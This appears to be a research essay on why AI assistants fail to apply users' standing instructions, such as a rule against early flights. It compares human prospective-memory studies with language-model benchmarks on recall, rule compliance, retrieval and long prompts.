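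Ball et al. (2020) summarise the usual results. People detect focal cues at a high rate, typically with negligible loss of speed or accuracy in their ongoing work. They detect non-focal cues considerably less often, and their ongoing work suffers. *Focal/Nonfocal Cue Effects in Prospective Memory* (2010) comes closest to a decisive test. In its fourth experiment, when ongoing work suffered little or not at all, people still responded fairly well to focal cues but almost never to non-focal ones.

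This favours the multiprocess theory, although a supporter of Smith could answer that some monitoring is too slight to show up in reaction times. Brain imaging gives the theory some independent support. In *Effects of cue focality on the neural mechanisms of prospective memory* (2016), Cona, Bisiacchi and colleagues combined the results of earlier imaging studies. They found that remembering to act on a non-focal cue mainly involves the left anterior prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, while focal cues involve the cerebellum and lower parts of the parietal lobe, further back.

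Monitoring can make people worse at another task they are doing at the same time. In an experiment by Guynn (2003), people memorised lists of five words while pressing keys to follow an asterisk around the screen. On some trials they also had to press Enter if a word named a fruit. They made fewer correct responses to the asterisk on those trials. The effect was large, with the fruit task accounting for 61% of the variation in their scores after excluding other experimental effects (a partial eta squared of 0.61).

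Guynn's participants also did worse on trials without the fruit task when those trials alternated with fruit trials than when they came in an unbroken block. She inferred that monitoring combines a general readiness to act, which lasts through a whole situation, with a check for the cue, which people make only when something relevant appears. Valdez and Bugg found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with better measurements, but they found little sign of it in a lexical decision task. Monitoring may therefore have these two parts only in some kinds of work.

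In the Denver request, 9 a.m. is close to a non-focal cue. The assistant has to compare prices and make sure the flight arrives before the meeting, but it can do both without considering whether the departure is too early for this user. If the user had asked "How early would I have to leave?", the departure time would be focal. Guynn's account suggests that a careful human travel agent might become alert to the client's rules as soon as a trip comes up and check them whenever a list of flights appears.

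### Stating a rule and ignoring it

People sometimes fail to act even when the cue is right in front of them. Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, studied goal neglect, the "disregard of a task requirement even though it has been understood and remembered". To the person, it feels as though the requirement slipped their mind.

In the task Duncan developed, pairs of letters and digits flash past on a screen. Participants must read out the letters on one side, ignore the digits, and switch sides when a particular symbol appears. *Binet's Error* notes that researchers count failures as neglect only after strict checks that participants understand and remember these instructions. Duncan and colleagues found that neglect appears when a task is new, when people get little feedback about their mistakes, and when they must meet several requirements at once.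 Under these conditions, it was extremely common in people with frontal lobe damage. It also occurred in some healthy people, mostly those who scored low on general intelligence.

The flight booking meets at least two of these conditions. The assistant has to satisfy a price, an arrival time and a departure rule. It gets no signal during booking that 7:15 is a mistake, so the user may be the first to notice.

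A later experiment shows that instructions can interfere with each other even when some of them are never needed. *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* (Bhandari and Duncan, 2014) describes this 2008 experiment, in which Duncan's group showed people pairs of digits surrounded by coloured shapes. Participants had to press a key on the side of the larger digit if the two shapes matched in colour or form but not both. Otherwise, they had to do nothing. One group had also learned to add up digits that appeared without shapes, but the experimenters told them that no such digits would appear in the main part of the test.

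Both groups then did the same task. The group with the unused rule was much more likely to ignore part of the instructions, often by pressing a key when the shapes matched in both respects. Many of these people could still state the rule correctly afterwards.

In their 2014 experiments, Bhandari and Duncan gave people tasks with two separate parts and made one part more complicated. People neglected a rule more often when there were additional rules in the same part, but additional rules in the other part made no difference. The neglect developed during the first few attempts, as people turned the instructions into a way of working. If assistants behaved similarly, the risk in adding every stored note to every prompt would come mainly from related notes, and five other travel rules would make an assistant more likely to neglect the 9 a.m. rule than fifty notes about cooking would.

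### Plans that name the moment to act

People can reduce such failures by deciding in advance what will remind them. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer calls a plan of the form "if X happens, then I will do Y" an implementation intention. *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* says such plans may work both because naming the situation makes a person quicker to notice it and because linking it to an action brings that action to mind when the situation arises.

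The best-known estimate of the benefit comes from a meta-analysis by Gollwitzer and Sheeran, which combined 94 independent studies with more than 8,000 participants. The average effect was *d* = 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 0.7), according to *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions*. Here *d* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, an effect of this size means that the average person with a plan did better than about 74% of those without one. Most people in the comparison groups already had the same goal, so the figure reflects what the plan added.

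Later estimates are mostly smaller. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* (2026) lists three earlier analyses of planning and healthy eating, with effects of 0.51, 0.33 and 0.26. The last fell to 0.12 after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour successful studies. All three analyses also included looser kinds of planning, which may have changed the result. Breitwieser and Reinelt (2026), in *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, found an effect of 0.31 for if-then plans across 42 studies with 12,957 children. At that size, the average child with a plan does better than about 62% of those without one. The benefit seems to be real but modest, and 0.65 is probably too high for everyday behaviour.

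For the flight rule, the plan would be "If I am choosing a flight, then I will rule out any that leaves before 9 a.m." The assistant will be choosing a flight in June, so this plan specifies when to apply the rule, which the assistant would have to work out from the user's own sentence. Some developers already store instructions as conditions and actions, though software can check a condition directly, without having to remember to do so.

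### Finished intentions that people carry out again

A reminder that works well can also outlast its purpose. In *Whoops, I Did It Again* (Scullin, Bugg and McDaniel, 2012), 73 students and 72 older adults learned to press the Q key whenever they saw either of two words, such as "corn" and "dancer". Both age groups did so at least 90% of the time. The experimenters then told them that this task was over and they no longer needed to press Q. After a short delay, they made 260 lexical decisions, in which each of the two words appeared five times.

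Of the older adults, 26% pressed Q at least once more, compared with 10% of the students. How often people did this depended on whether the cue words always appeared on a coloured background, which made them conspicuous, and on whether participants did lexical decisions throughout or began with a different task. The table gives the average share of old cue words at which people still pressed Q.

| Cue and task | Students | Older adults |
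|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous cue, same task as before | 18% | 44% |
| Conspicuous cue, different task | 0% | 6% |
| Ordinary cue, same task as before | 2% | 8% |

An earlier study by the same group used an ordinary cue and a different task, and it produced no such errors. A conspicuous cue and a familiar task had a much stronger effect together than either had alone.

These errors also bear on the dispute between the two theories, because participants had no reason to monitor for "corn" once the task was over, yet the word evidently still brought the key press to mind. One older adult who made no errors said, "I had to stop myself from doing so." The age difference remained after the researchers excluded people who said they might have misunderstood the instructions, so confusion does not explain the results. Older adults who made errors also did worse on tests of holding back a response,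 which suggests that they remembered the intention and failed to suppress it.

Later experiments confirm these errors, though not always the effect of age. Scullin and Bugg (2013), in *Failing to Forget*, found that about a quarter of their participants repeated an intended action after the task was finished. Bugg, Scullin and McDaniel (2013), in *Strengthening encoding via implementation intention formation increases prospective memory commission errors*, tested a technique that helps people remember to act. Some participants said their intention aloud three times as a plan and pictured themselves carrying it out. This doubled the risk that they would repeat the action after the task was finished, in young and old alike, and the two age groups did not differ significantly.

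Suppose the user moves next door to the airport in May and withdraws the flight rule. A human assistant would be most likely to keep hiding early flights when the same client asks for the same kind of booking in June and the assistant notices a 7:15 departure. Practice may reduce this risk. Bugg, Scullin and Rauvola cite evidence in *Forgetting no-longer-relevant prospective memory intentions is (sometimes) harder with age* that young adults are less likely to act on a withdrawn intention if they carried it out many times than if they never had the chance to.

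### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Between March and June, a person may see an advertisement for flights and think of the rule, which refreshes their memory of it, or they may slowly forget it. A language model does nothing between sessions, so it neither rehearses the rule nor forgets it, although other software may rewrite the note in the meantime. The human experiments provide little evidence about long delays in any case. Scullin and colleagues filled their delays with a vocabulary test and a few word decisions, and *Dissociating sub-processes of aftereffects of completed intentions* acknowledges that laboratory delays are often short compared with those in real life.

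A model also cannot monitor for anything between requests. The nearest equivalent is within a session, when an agent works through one list of fares after another with the rule somewhere in its context window. Even then, monitoring may not slow a model for the reason it slows people, who have limited attention to divide between the cue and their work. A model processes the stored rule and the list of fares together. The human results do not establish that it does worse at one because of the other, so this has to be measured on models.

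People and AI assistants also differ in how they forget a withdrawn instruction. A user can delete an assistant's note, but nobody can delete an intention from a person's head. If the note was the only copy, the rule cannot come back later. If the old conversation is still searchable, the rule could return, but because of a leftover record rather than a failure to suppress a habit.

The link between goal neglect and intelligence may not hold for AI models either. It comes from comparisons between people, so it does not imply that a model with higher benchmark scores will neglect fewer rules.

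Finally, most of these experiments test a single deferred act, such as pressing a key when a word appears, and someone who forgets makes the error of doing nothing. "Never book me a flight that leaves before 9 a.m." is a prohibition, which an assistant can obey by doing nothing. The rule matters only when the assistant is about to choose a flight, so the assistant has to interrupt an action already under way. Some psychologists have widened the idea of prospective memory to include remembering not to do something, such as not mentioning a surprise party. But their experiments mostly concern old habits that people have to suppress, and a habit ends when the person stops. The flight rule applies to every trip until the user withdraws it, so an assistant that leaves out the early flight in June has to do so again in July.

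## Do language models remember to act?

Researchers have adapted the psychologists' method to test whether language models make the same mistake as people. They tell a model something, give it other things to do, and then present the cue without comment. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,265 tasks of this kind.

Each task opens with a remark by the user, continues with turns about other things, and ends with a message that makes the remark important again. In one task, the user is on a strict savings plan and must not place any takeout order of more than $50 for the next two weeks. Later the user asks the assistant to order an $85 sushi platter. The task has three versions:

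| Version | What the user finally asks for | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The $85 platter | Point out the limit |
| Overloaded | The $85 platter and a recipe for pasta | Point out the limit |
| Negative | A $25 sandwich meal | Say nothing about the limit |

The overloaded version tests whether the model still notices the cue when it has something else to do. The negative version catches models that bring up old remarks at every opportunity. In some negative tasks, the user has already solved the problem, for instance by ending a screen share with a client before opening a bank account.

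Each scenario outside the programming tasks also has a recall test, which adds a direct question to the same conversation, such as "Where did you put the laptop charger?"

The researchers kept a scenario only if GPT-4.1 could solve it when given only the remark and the cue but could not guess the right response without the remark. GPT-4o scored the answers and agreed with each of two human judges on at least 93% of a sample of 104. Every task takes place within one conversation, even when its timestamps are days apart. The benchmark therefore measures only the last factor in the three-factor formula, P(followed, given in the prompt), apart from a few runs with memory systems.

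### Recall stays high while action falls

Zhang and colleagues lengthened the conversations by inserting unrelated dialogue. GPT-4o passed at least 98% of the recall tests at every length up to 100,000 tokens. It acted on more than 90% of the remarks when the conversation contained only the remark and the cue, but on fewer than 40% at 100,000 tokens. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B that reasons before it answers fell from 96% to 44%.

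The recall-compliance gap is the share of instructions that a model can recall but doesn't follow. At 100,000 tokens, GPT-4o recalled 98% of instructions and followed 40%, so its gap is at least 98 − 40 = 58%. The gap is larger if the model followed some instructions it couldn't recall. This is strong evidence for the second view, because the instructions in the gap were in the prompt and the model could report them.

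GPT-4o is an old model, though, and GPT-5.2 held up much better. At high reasoning effort, it acted on 98.2% of clean cues in conversations of about 2,500 tokens and on 92.6% in conversations of about 40,000 tokens.

Rules were also an exception to the decline. At 100,000 tokens, GPT-4o still acted on about 90% of the tasks in which the user had stated a rule, like the limit on takeout orders, probably because the cue repeats words from the rule. The cue and the rule shared at least one content word in 95% of these tasks, whereas in three of the other four groups of tasks, at least 94% of the pairs shared none. We therefore can't tell from the benchmark whether models find rules easier because they are rules or because the cue resembles them. The Denver request resembles the flight rule very little, but the list of fares has a departure time on every line, so an assistant that reads the list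 with the rule in its prompt might do better than the overall figures suggest.

Most of the remarks in *TriggerBench* are not instructions. For example, one user mentions putting a camera case on a rack at the far end of a train carriage but never asks for a reminder. When the researchers added an explicit request, such as "please give me a heads-up", GPT-4.1 acted on 100% of clean cues in the group of tasks that includes the camera case, up from 57.4%. In the 40,000-token conversations, it improved from 31.5% to 80.6%.

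With explicit rules, GPT-4.1's score rose from 64.7% to 87.2% on overloaded cues, where the user asks for something else in the same message. It rose from 96.2% to 99.2% on clean cues, where there was less room for improvement. "Never book me a flight that leaves before 9 a.m." is an explicit instruction, so the higher figures are the better guide to how well a model would follow it. The model still missed about one rule in eight on overloaded cues.

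### Does more reasoning solve the problem?

The table gives the share of tasks in which each model responded correctly, in the shorter conversations.

| Model | Clean | Overloaded | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 22.3% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4% | 36.7% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, instruction version | 68.7% | 35.7% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 92.8% | 64.1% | 62.6% |
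| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 89.8% | 64.6% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 96.7% | 87.7% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 98.2% | 91.6% | 43.9% |

An assistant that gave a reminder every time would score 0% on the negative tasks and 100% on the other two types. GPT-5.2 at high effort partly behaved this way, giving a needless reminder in 56% of the negative tasks. GPT-4o rarely did so, but it missed more than three quarters of the overloaded cues.

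Zhang and colleagues suggest that highly proactive models may have picked up a habit of always reminding. If so, reasoning doesn't seem to cause it in GPT-5.2, which gave needless reminders about as often without reasoning. More reasoning largely solved the problem of noticing a cue while busy, raising the model's score on overloaded cues by 27 points. But it did not help the model judge when an old remark no longer applied, and its score on negative tasks barely changed.

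The test's prompt may account for some of the needless reminders, because it tells the model to watch for earlier rules and that a reminder is better than letting the user forget. Changing the prompt mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other. On a subset of 260 tasks, the researchers instead warned GPT-5.2 that false alarms were heavily penalised. Its score on negative tasks rose from 41.7% to 55%, but its score on overloaded cues fell from 92% to 57%. Telling GPT-4o to be "hyper-vigilant" had the opposite effect, raising its overloaded score from 19% to 65% and lowering its negative score from 88.3% to 53.3%.

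Reasoning before the cue can also make a model less likely to act on it. In another experiment, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B had to solve a competition mathematics problem between the remark and the cue. It acted on about 76% of cues after problems that took about 3,000 tokens of reasoning, and on about 40% after those that took 50,000. Whether the model solved the problem also mattered. Among problems that took between 30,000 and 50,000 tokens, it acted on 47.1% of cues when it had solved the problem and 37.8% when it had not.

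Zhang and colleagues infer that hard problems use up capacity the model needs for remembering. Another possible explanation is that failed attempts leave more confusing text in the prompt. The researchers had to alter the model's usual chat format to keep its old reasoning in the conversation, so an assistant that discards old reasoning would avoid much of the effect.

### Notes in view and notes that have to be found

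*TriggerBench* also compares ways of giving GPT-4.1 the earlier remark. The model responded correctly in 60.0% of all tasks with the full conversation, and in 51.6% with plain retrieval, which placed the six most similar turns in the prompt. A simplified copy of the memory system Letta did slightly better than the full conversation, at 62.3%. This copy always keeps up to 2,000 characters of notes in the prompt, and a language model decides after each turn whether to change them.

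Plain retrieval did worst when the user added a second request, because the addition changed the search query. In the rule tasks, retrieval found the user's rule 95.5% of the time with a clean cue and 69.9% of the time with one overloaded by a second request. The permanent notes, which don't depend on the cue, contained about 90% of these rules in both cases.

The system with permanent notes scored two points higher overall than the full conversation. It scored about 10 points higher on tasks where the assistant should speak up, but 22 points lower on tasks where it should stay silent. Its overall score was higher because the benchmark has more than three times as many tasks where the assistant should speak up. The result supports keeping the note about the flight rule in view, but it does not show that the assistant would apply the note only to the right flights.

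Searching harder would not easily fix retrieval. Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall*, studied assistants that bring up a stored note whenever its similarity to the user's message passes a threshold. Suppose an assistant has *N* irrelevant notes, and each independently passes the threshold with probability *p*. The chance of at least one false alarm is then

α = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

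To keep α at 5%, *p* can be at most about 1 in 160 with 8 notes and about 1 in 40,000 with 2,048. A threshold strict enough for 2,048 notes also excludes most of the notes that matter.

A similarity threshold that gave 5% false alarms with 8 stored notes gave 84% to 100% with 2,048, in stores built from histories of many chat sessions. Similarity search found at most 9% of the relevant remarks when Chen and Wang tested it on *TriggerBench* with false alarms kept low. A user probably has far fewer standing instructions than other notes, so a system could keep the instructions in a short separate list. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) proposes something similar for unfinished intentions, with one process to maintain them and another to decide when to act.

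### Formatting rules under a second task

In *TriggerBench* the cue can come long after the remark. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) tested whether models forget a rule even when it is in the same prompt as the task. A typical prompt contains a request for an article written entirely in capital letters, followed by a trivia question or an arithmetic problem. Mittal ran more than 8,000 prompts on OpenAI's o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Simple programs checked the answers, which avoided misreadings by a judge model.

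Without a second task, the three models followed between 86% and 89% of the rules. Adding one lowered compliance in every combination of model and task. Mittal reports drops of 2 to 21%, although the detailed results show drops of 1.1 to 19.5 percentage points. Adding five arithmetic problems lowered each model's compliance the most.

The kind of rule made a large difference. This table shows how much compliance changed, in percentage points, when the prompt also contained one arithmetic problem.

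| Rule | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| End with an exact phrase | −17 | −50 | −17 |
| Answer in the JSON data format | +6 | −17 | −50 |
| Use an exact number of bullet points | −12 | −44 | −11 |
| Use no commas | 0 | −11 | 0 |
| Avoid certain words | 0 | 0 | +6 |

Mittal proposes that a model can apply a ban on commas at every word, but must add a required ending once, hundreds of words later. This would fit the idea of prospective memory well. But the experiment has only six prompts for each type of rule, repeated with different second tasks, so one prompt can shift a result by 17 percentage points.

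Some of the failures also don't look like forgetting. One prompt asks for a rap song about Alexander the Great, with the instruction to finish the song with "Peace!" and add nothing after it. It then asks for a summary of a news article. o4-mini ended the song with "Peace!" and then wrote the summary. Mittal's checker counted this as a failure because "Peace!" did not end the whole answer, but o4-mini had followed the instruction under a reasonable reading of the prompt.

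Mittal read 187 answers that got the second task right but broke the rule. In 44, the model wrote the required ending too early, as in the song, and in 19 it applied a rule for the whole answer to only one part. About a third of these failures may therefore come from misjudging the rule's scope, meaning when it applies. It is similarly unclear whether the flight rule applies to the second leg of a connecting journey.

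Formatting rules also seemed to make the work itself worse. On a single arithmetic problem, a rule lowered o4-mini's accuracy from 93.3% to 85.9%. Mittal reports a fall from 93% to 27%, but that compares one problem without a rule to three problems with a rule. The model did better with five problems and a rule (53.7%) than with three, which suggests that something other than the rule contributed to the 27%.

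### How much a reminder helps

Mittal then put the rule at the top of the prompt under the heading "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION" and ended with a sentence telling the model to remember it. Compliance rose to between 90% and 100%.

This comparison overstates the reminder's effect because the new prompt also left out the original writing task, so the model had only the second task to do. With one arithmetic problem, its answers were about half as long. Compliance was even higher than when the models had only the original task, so the new prompt must have done more than undo the effect of adding a second task.

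Mittal's prompts with up to five rules provide a fairer test, because the two versions differed only in whether they had a reminder sentence at the end. On average, the reminder raised the share of answers that followed every rule by 5.8 percentage points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. The effect was erratic, from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 20 for o4-mini, but each combination had only ten prompts.

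Repeating an instruction had a much larger effect in *Lost in Context Compaction*, where the original was up to 100,000 tokens away, than in Mittal's prompts, where the rule was already close to the task. A reminder probably helps most when it repeats a distant rule close to the task, so a user who has just stated the flight rule would gain little by adding "remember".

On the same prompts, with five rules and three arithmetic problems, o4-mini followed every rule in 32.5% of its answers, and Llama in 75%. Some decline is inevitable as rules are added. If a model follows each rule 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will follow all five only 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 59% of the time. A user with a long list of standing instructions can therefore expect frequent lapses, even if the model follows each instruction fairly reliably on its own.

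Frequent reminders can also make an assistant act when it should not. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex, in a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, the model chose an everyday activity and decided whether any deferred task, such as taking asthma medication at 9 p.m., was due. For some tasks, it had to check a clock, an email account or another source to tell.

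The score, called F1, penalises both tasks that the model missed and actions that were not due:

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

Here *TP* is the number of correct actions, *FP* the number of actions that were not due, and *FN* the number of missed tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% when it could choose whether to receive regular prompts to check its sources. Across all eight models, this arrangement averaged 65.1%, the highest average of the eight arrangements that Liu and Gabriel tried.

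With automatic prompts every 30 simulated minutes, the eight models' average score fell from 60.0% to 57.8%, and together they took 489 actions that were not due, compared with 199 without prompts. On tasks that the models learned about on one day and had to carry out on another, they averaged no more than 50% under any arrangement. That figure comes from only seven tasks in one invented week, which the models played through as a continuous simulation rather than as separate sessions with a user.

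### Are prohibitions easier to follow than requirements?

In Mittal's prompts with several rules, models followed prohibitions more reliably than any other kind of rule. All three models obeyed the ban on commas every time and avoided forbidden words at least 99% of the time. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found the reverse for rules in a policy file. As a conversation went on, models obeyed prohibitions less often but kept following requirements.

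Other studies are also divided. *Don't Say It!* (2026) tested models, including Google's Gemma-3-4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, on the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using certain related words. Only 25% to 34% of their descriptions succeeded before the models were given the words to avoid. After that, the models mostly complied, although turning off reasoning lowered success to 72.2%.

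*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined how bans on saying a word fail in one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In 27% of the failures, the ban had made the model more likely to say the word. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that models seemed to follow "use X" more easily than "do not use Y". They followed rules more than 99% of the time when the rules matched how they would have written the code anyway, and about 9 percentage points less often when the rules went against it.

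This last finding may explain part of the disagreement. A ban is easy to follow if the model would rarely do the forbidden thing anyway, and a requirement is hard to follow if it goes against a habit. This can't be the whole explanation, because models normally use commas constantly but still avoided them when told to. The distance between the instruction and the answer may also matter, since Mittal's bans were always close to the answer.

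The flight rule prohibits what the assistant would otherwise do, which is to book the cheapest ticket. The user could instead say, "Only book me flights that leave at 9 a.m. or later", which excludes the same flights. The programming results give some reason to prefer this wording, but a proper test would have to compare both versions of the same rule.

### Standing rules in real projects

All these experiments use invented tasks. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) studied real software projects in which a coding agent loads a file of the developers' instructions in every session, as Claude Code does. They used small programs, generated by a language model, to check 2,053 instructions against code that GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex had already produced.

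The agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant code change, 37.3% in none, and 8.3% in some. This pattern would be strange if the failures were momentary lapses. Suppose an agent had a 60% chance of following any instruction on each occasion, close to the average in the study. Over five occasions, it would follow about 8% of instructions every time, 1% never, and 91% some of the time. Among instructions with at least five relevant changes, Voria and colleagues found that agents followed only 13.8% some of the time.

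Part of this split comes from how compliance was measured. One of the researchers inspected 94 of the checking programs and found that only 71.3% tested the instruction correctly. The most common fault was to treat an example in the file as a literal requirement, which can make an agent appear never to follow an instruction it does follow. Agents would also have done some of what the instructions asked without being told. But if a good share of the 37.3% is real, occasional forgetfulness doesn't explain it well. An agent that breaks the same instruction every time is more likely to have misunderstood it or to be following something that conflicts with it.

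## Third view: the model reads the instruction and something else outweighs it

When an agent breaks an instruction every time, something else may be outweighing it. On this view, the assistant had the flight rule in its prompt when it booked the 7:15, but something else influenced the answer more, perhaps a habit from training, other retrieved notes, the length of the prompt, or another instruction, such as the user's own request for the cheapest way to reach Denver.

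Much of the evidence comes from research on RAG, where models can give a wrong answer even with the right document in the prompt.

### The right document and a wrong answer

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, asked how many errors remain when the retrieved documents contain enough information. They call a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply this definition to about 1,450 questions from three benchmarks. On a separate set of 115 examples, its labels matched human judges' labels 93% of the time.

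Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Gemma 27B then answered the questions, each in a single prompt. The three larger models did well when the context was sufficient, but all four still made errors. When they failed, they usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Joren and colleagues conclude that better retrieval alone cannot solve the problem. Some of these errors are debatable because the document contradicted the benchmark's official answer. Newer models have also replaced all four.

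### Habits from training

A document may have little effect on a model's answer because the model learned something different in training. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) examines how the document's influence changes during instruction tuning, when a model learns from examples of requests and good answers. The researchers gave three small models, Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B, passages that contradicted well-known facts and checked whether the answers followed the passages.

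Instruction tuning at first made Llama2-7B rely more on a passage the user provides, as one would expect. Its reliance rose from 30% to 60%, but then fell to about 35% as tuning continued, while its scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. Explicitly telling the models to prioritize the passage did not prevent the decline.

One of their tests is closer to a standing instruction. It asks the model to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" instead of the usual "fonder". Llama2-7B complied 40% of the time before tuning. Its compliance peaked at 70% during tuning and then fell.

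More recent models follow text that contradicts their own knowledge far more often. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 factual questions, each paired with a sentence that stated a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave that answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had answered from their own knowledge earlier in the conversation, the figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Models accepted the wrong answer less often when the fact was well known. Llama 4 Maverick accepted it for 85% of the most obscure subjects and 54% of the most famous.

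The flight rule may carry less weight if the system retrieves it only after the assistant has recommended the 7:15, because that answer is already in the conversation. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes a case in which a model's earlier answer seems to have outweighed a later instruction. Alibaba's Qwen3 had written a tutorial on Python functions, and when the user asked it to reflect on its response, it wrote another tutorial.

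Laboratory tests may also exaggerate how often a model resists what it reads. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared two artificial datasets with 5,490 pairs of real claims and passages found by web search. They measured how far a passage moves a model towards the answer it supports. When the passage raises that answer's probability, the change is

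Δ*P* = (*P*<sub>with</sub> − *P*<sub>without</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>without</sub>)

The same formula could measure the effect of the flight note. Suppose an assistant picks a flight after 9 a.m. with probability 0.4 without the note and 0.7 with it. Then Δ*P* = (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5, so the note has half of its maximum possible effect.

On the artificial data, passages that refuted a claim often made Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B less likely to reject it. This rarely happened with real passages, which also contradicted the model less often. For Llama, 58% of real supporting passages did so, compared with 97% in one of the artificial sets.

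These experiments mostly concern facts. A habit of writing or acting may be harder to override, because training rewards it across many different requests. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests this with instructions that go against what models usually learn, such as a request for deliberate typos. It calls models' resistance to such instructions "cognitive inertia".

One such habit was ChatGPT's use of the em dash, a long dash that many readers had come to see as a sign of AI writing. Some users banned it in their custom instructions, but ChatGPT kept using it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*. Custom instructions apply to all chats, so the ban was probably in the prompt. The ban also applied to every sentence, so ChatGPT did not have to recognise an unusual situation to follow it. The first two views therefore explain this case poorly.

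In late 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do" when custom instructions tell it not to use em dashes, as Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* reports. In its own post, quoted in heise online's *Sam Altman*, OpenAI said more cautiously that ChatGPT had become better at avoiding them when given that instruction. ChatGPT still used em dashes in its ordinary writing, so OpenAI had apparently given the instruction more influence without removing the model's tendency to use them.

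Neither post gives a compliance rate or explains the cause. They also aren't evidence that the fix lasted, because OpenAI has since replaced the models behind ChatGPT, and an old behavior can return in a new model.

### Other notes in the prompt

In June the system may retrieve the flight rule along with notes that the user has a sister in Denver and likes cheap hotels. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models use relevant text and ignore the rest. It gave 11 models, with GPT-4.1 among the largest, passages that were helpful, were irrelevant, or contradicted the model's knowledge. It also tested seven techniques for changing how much a model relies on a passage.

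No technique worked well for all three kinds of passage. Those that made models follow contradicting passages more often also tended to make irrelevant passages more influential. The trade-off is visible in two of the best combinations on a set of questions with Wikipedia passages:

| Model and technique | Followed relevant passages | Kept its answer despite irrelevant ones |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B, with additional training | 74% | 46% |
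| Qwen 2.5 7B, with separate checks of relevance and accuracy | 59% | 73% |

The two models differ in size, so the technique does not account for the whole difference. Still, a developer who makes an assistant follow its notes more closely should expect it to follow the wrong notes more often too.

*The Distracting Effect* (2025) describes earlier research in which irrelevant passages made answers worse when they seemed related to the question, but random passages did not. Systems also made more mistakes with irrelevant passages from a strong search than with those from a weak one, presumably because a strong search finds passages that seem more relevant. For the Denver request, notes about Denver and cheap hotels would therefore be more distracting than notes about soup.

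An irrelevant document can also make a model too willing to answer. Without documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of the questions that Joren and colleagues asked, and Gemini 1.5 Pro declined all of them. With documents, Claude declined 52% and Gemini 18.6%. Some of this drop is expected, because documents supply answers, but both models also gave many wrong answers when the documents did not contain enough information. A travel assistant could make a similar mistake if a few notes about the user's trips led it to book without asking about departure times.

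### A long prompt

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2024), the best-known early result on long prompts, found that models used information from the middle of a long text less well than information near its beginning or end. This suggested putting important text at one end, but later results make that advice look insufficient. Position hardly mattered in the short passages of *CUB*, and models can do worse with long prompts even when the information is in the best place.

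Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* by lengthening short problems. They put the information needed for a problem at the start of a prompt, the question at the end, and up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays in between. They also asked the models to copy out the information and the question exactly, to check that the models could still find both.

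Llama-3.1-8B copied 970 of 1,000 exam problems perfectly at the full length, about as many as when the problems were short. Although it could still find the text, its accuracy in solving the problems fell by 24.2%.

The essays might have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank spaces. Accuracy still fell. They then blocked the models from processing the filler, which left only the information and the question, the same distance apart as before. The table gives accuracy with no filler and with 30,000 blocked tokens.

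| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, short | Llama-3.1-8B, long | Mistral-7B, short | Mistral-7B, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add three numbers from a list | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple-choice exams | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Write a short program | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Even when the information was right next to the question, putting 30,000 blank tokens before it lowered accuracy by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. Repeating the flight rule beside the request may therefore help less in a long session than in a short one, at least for small models.

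Larger models were more robust. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 percentage points on school mathematics problems and none on addition problems, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on school mathematics. The results for Claude are hard to interpret because two tasks have identical rows of figures. GPT-5.2's small decline in the longer *TriggerBench* conversations also suggests length has become less of a problem.

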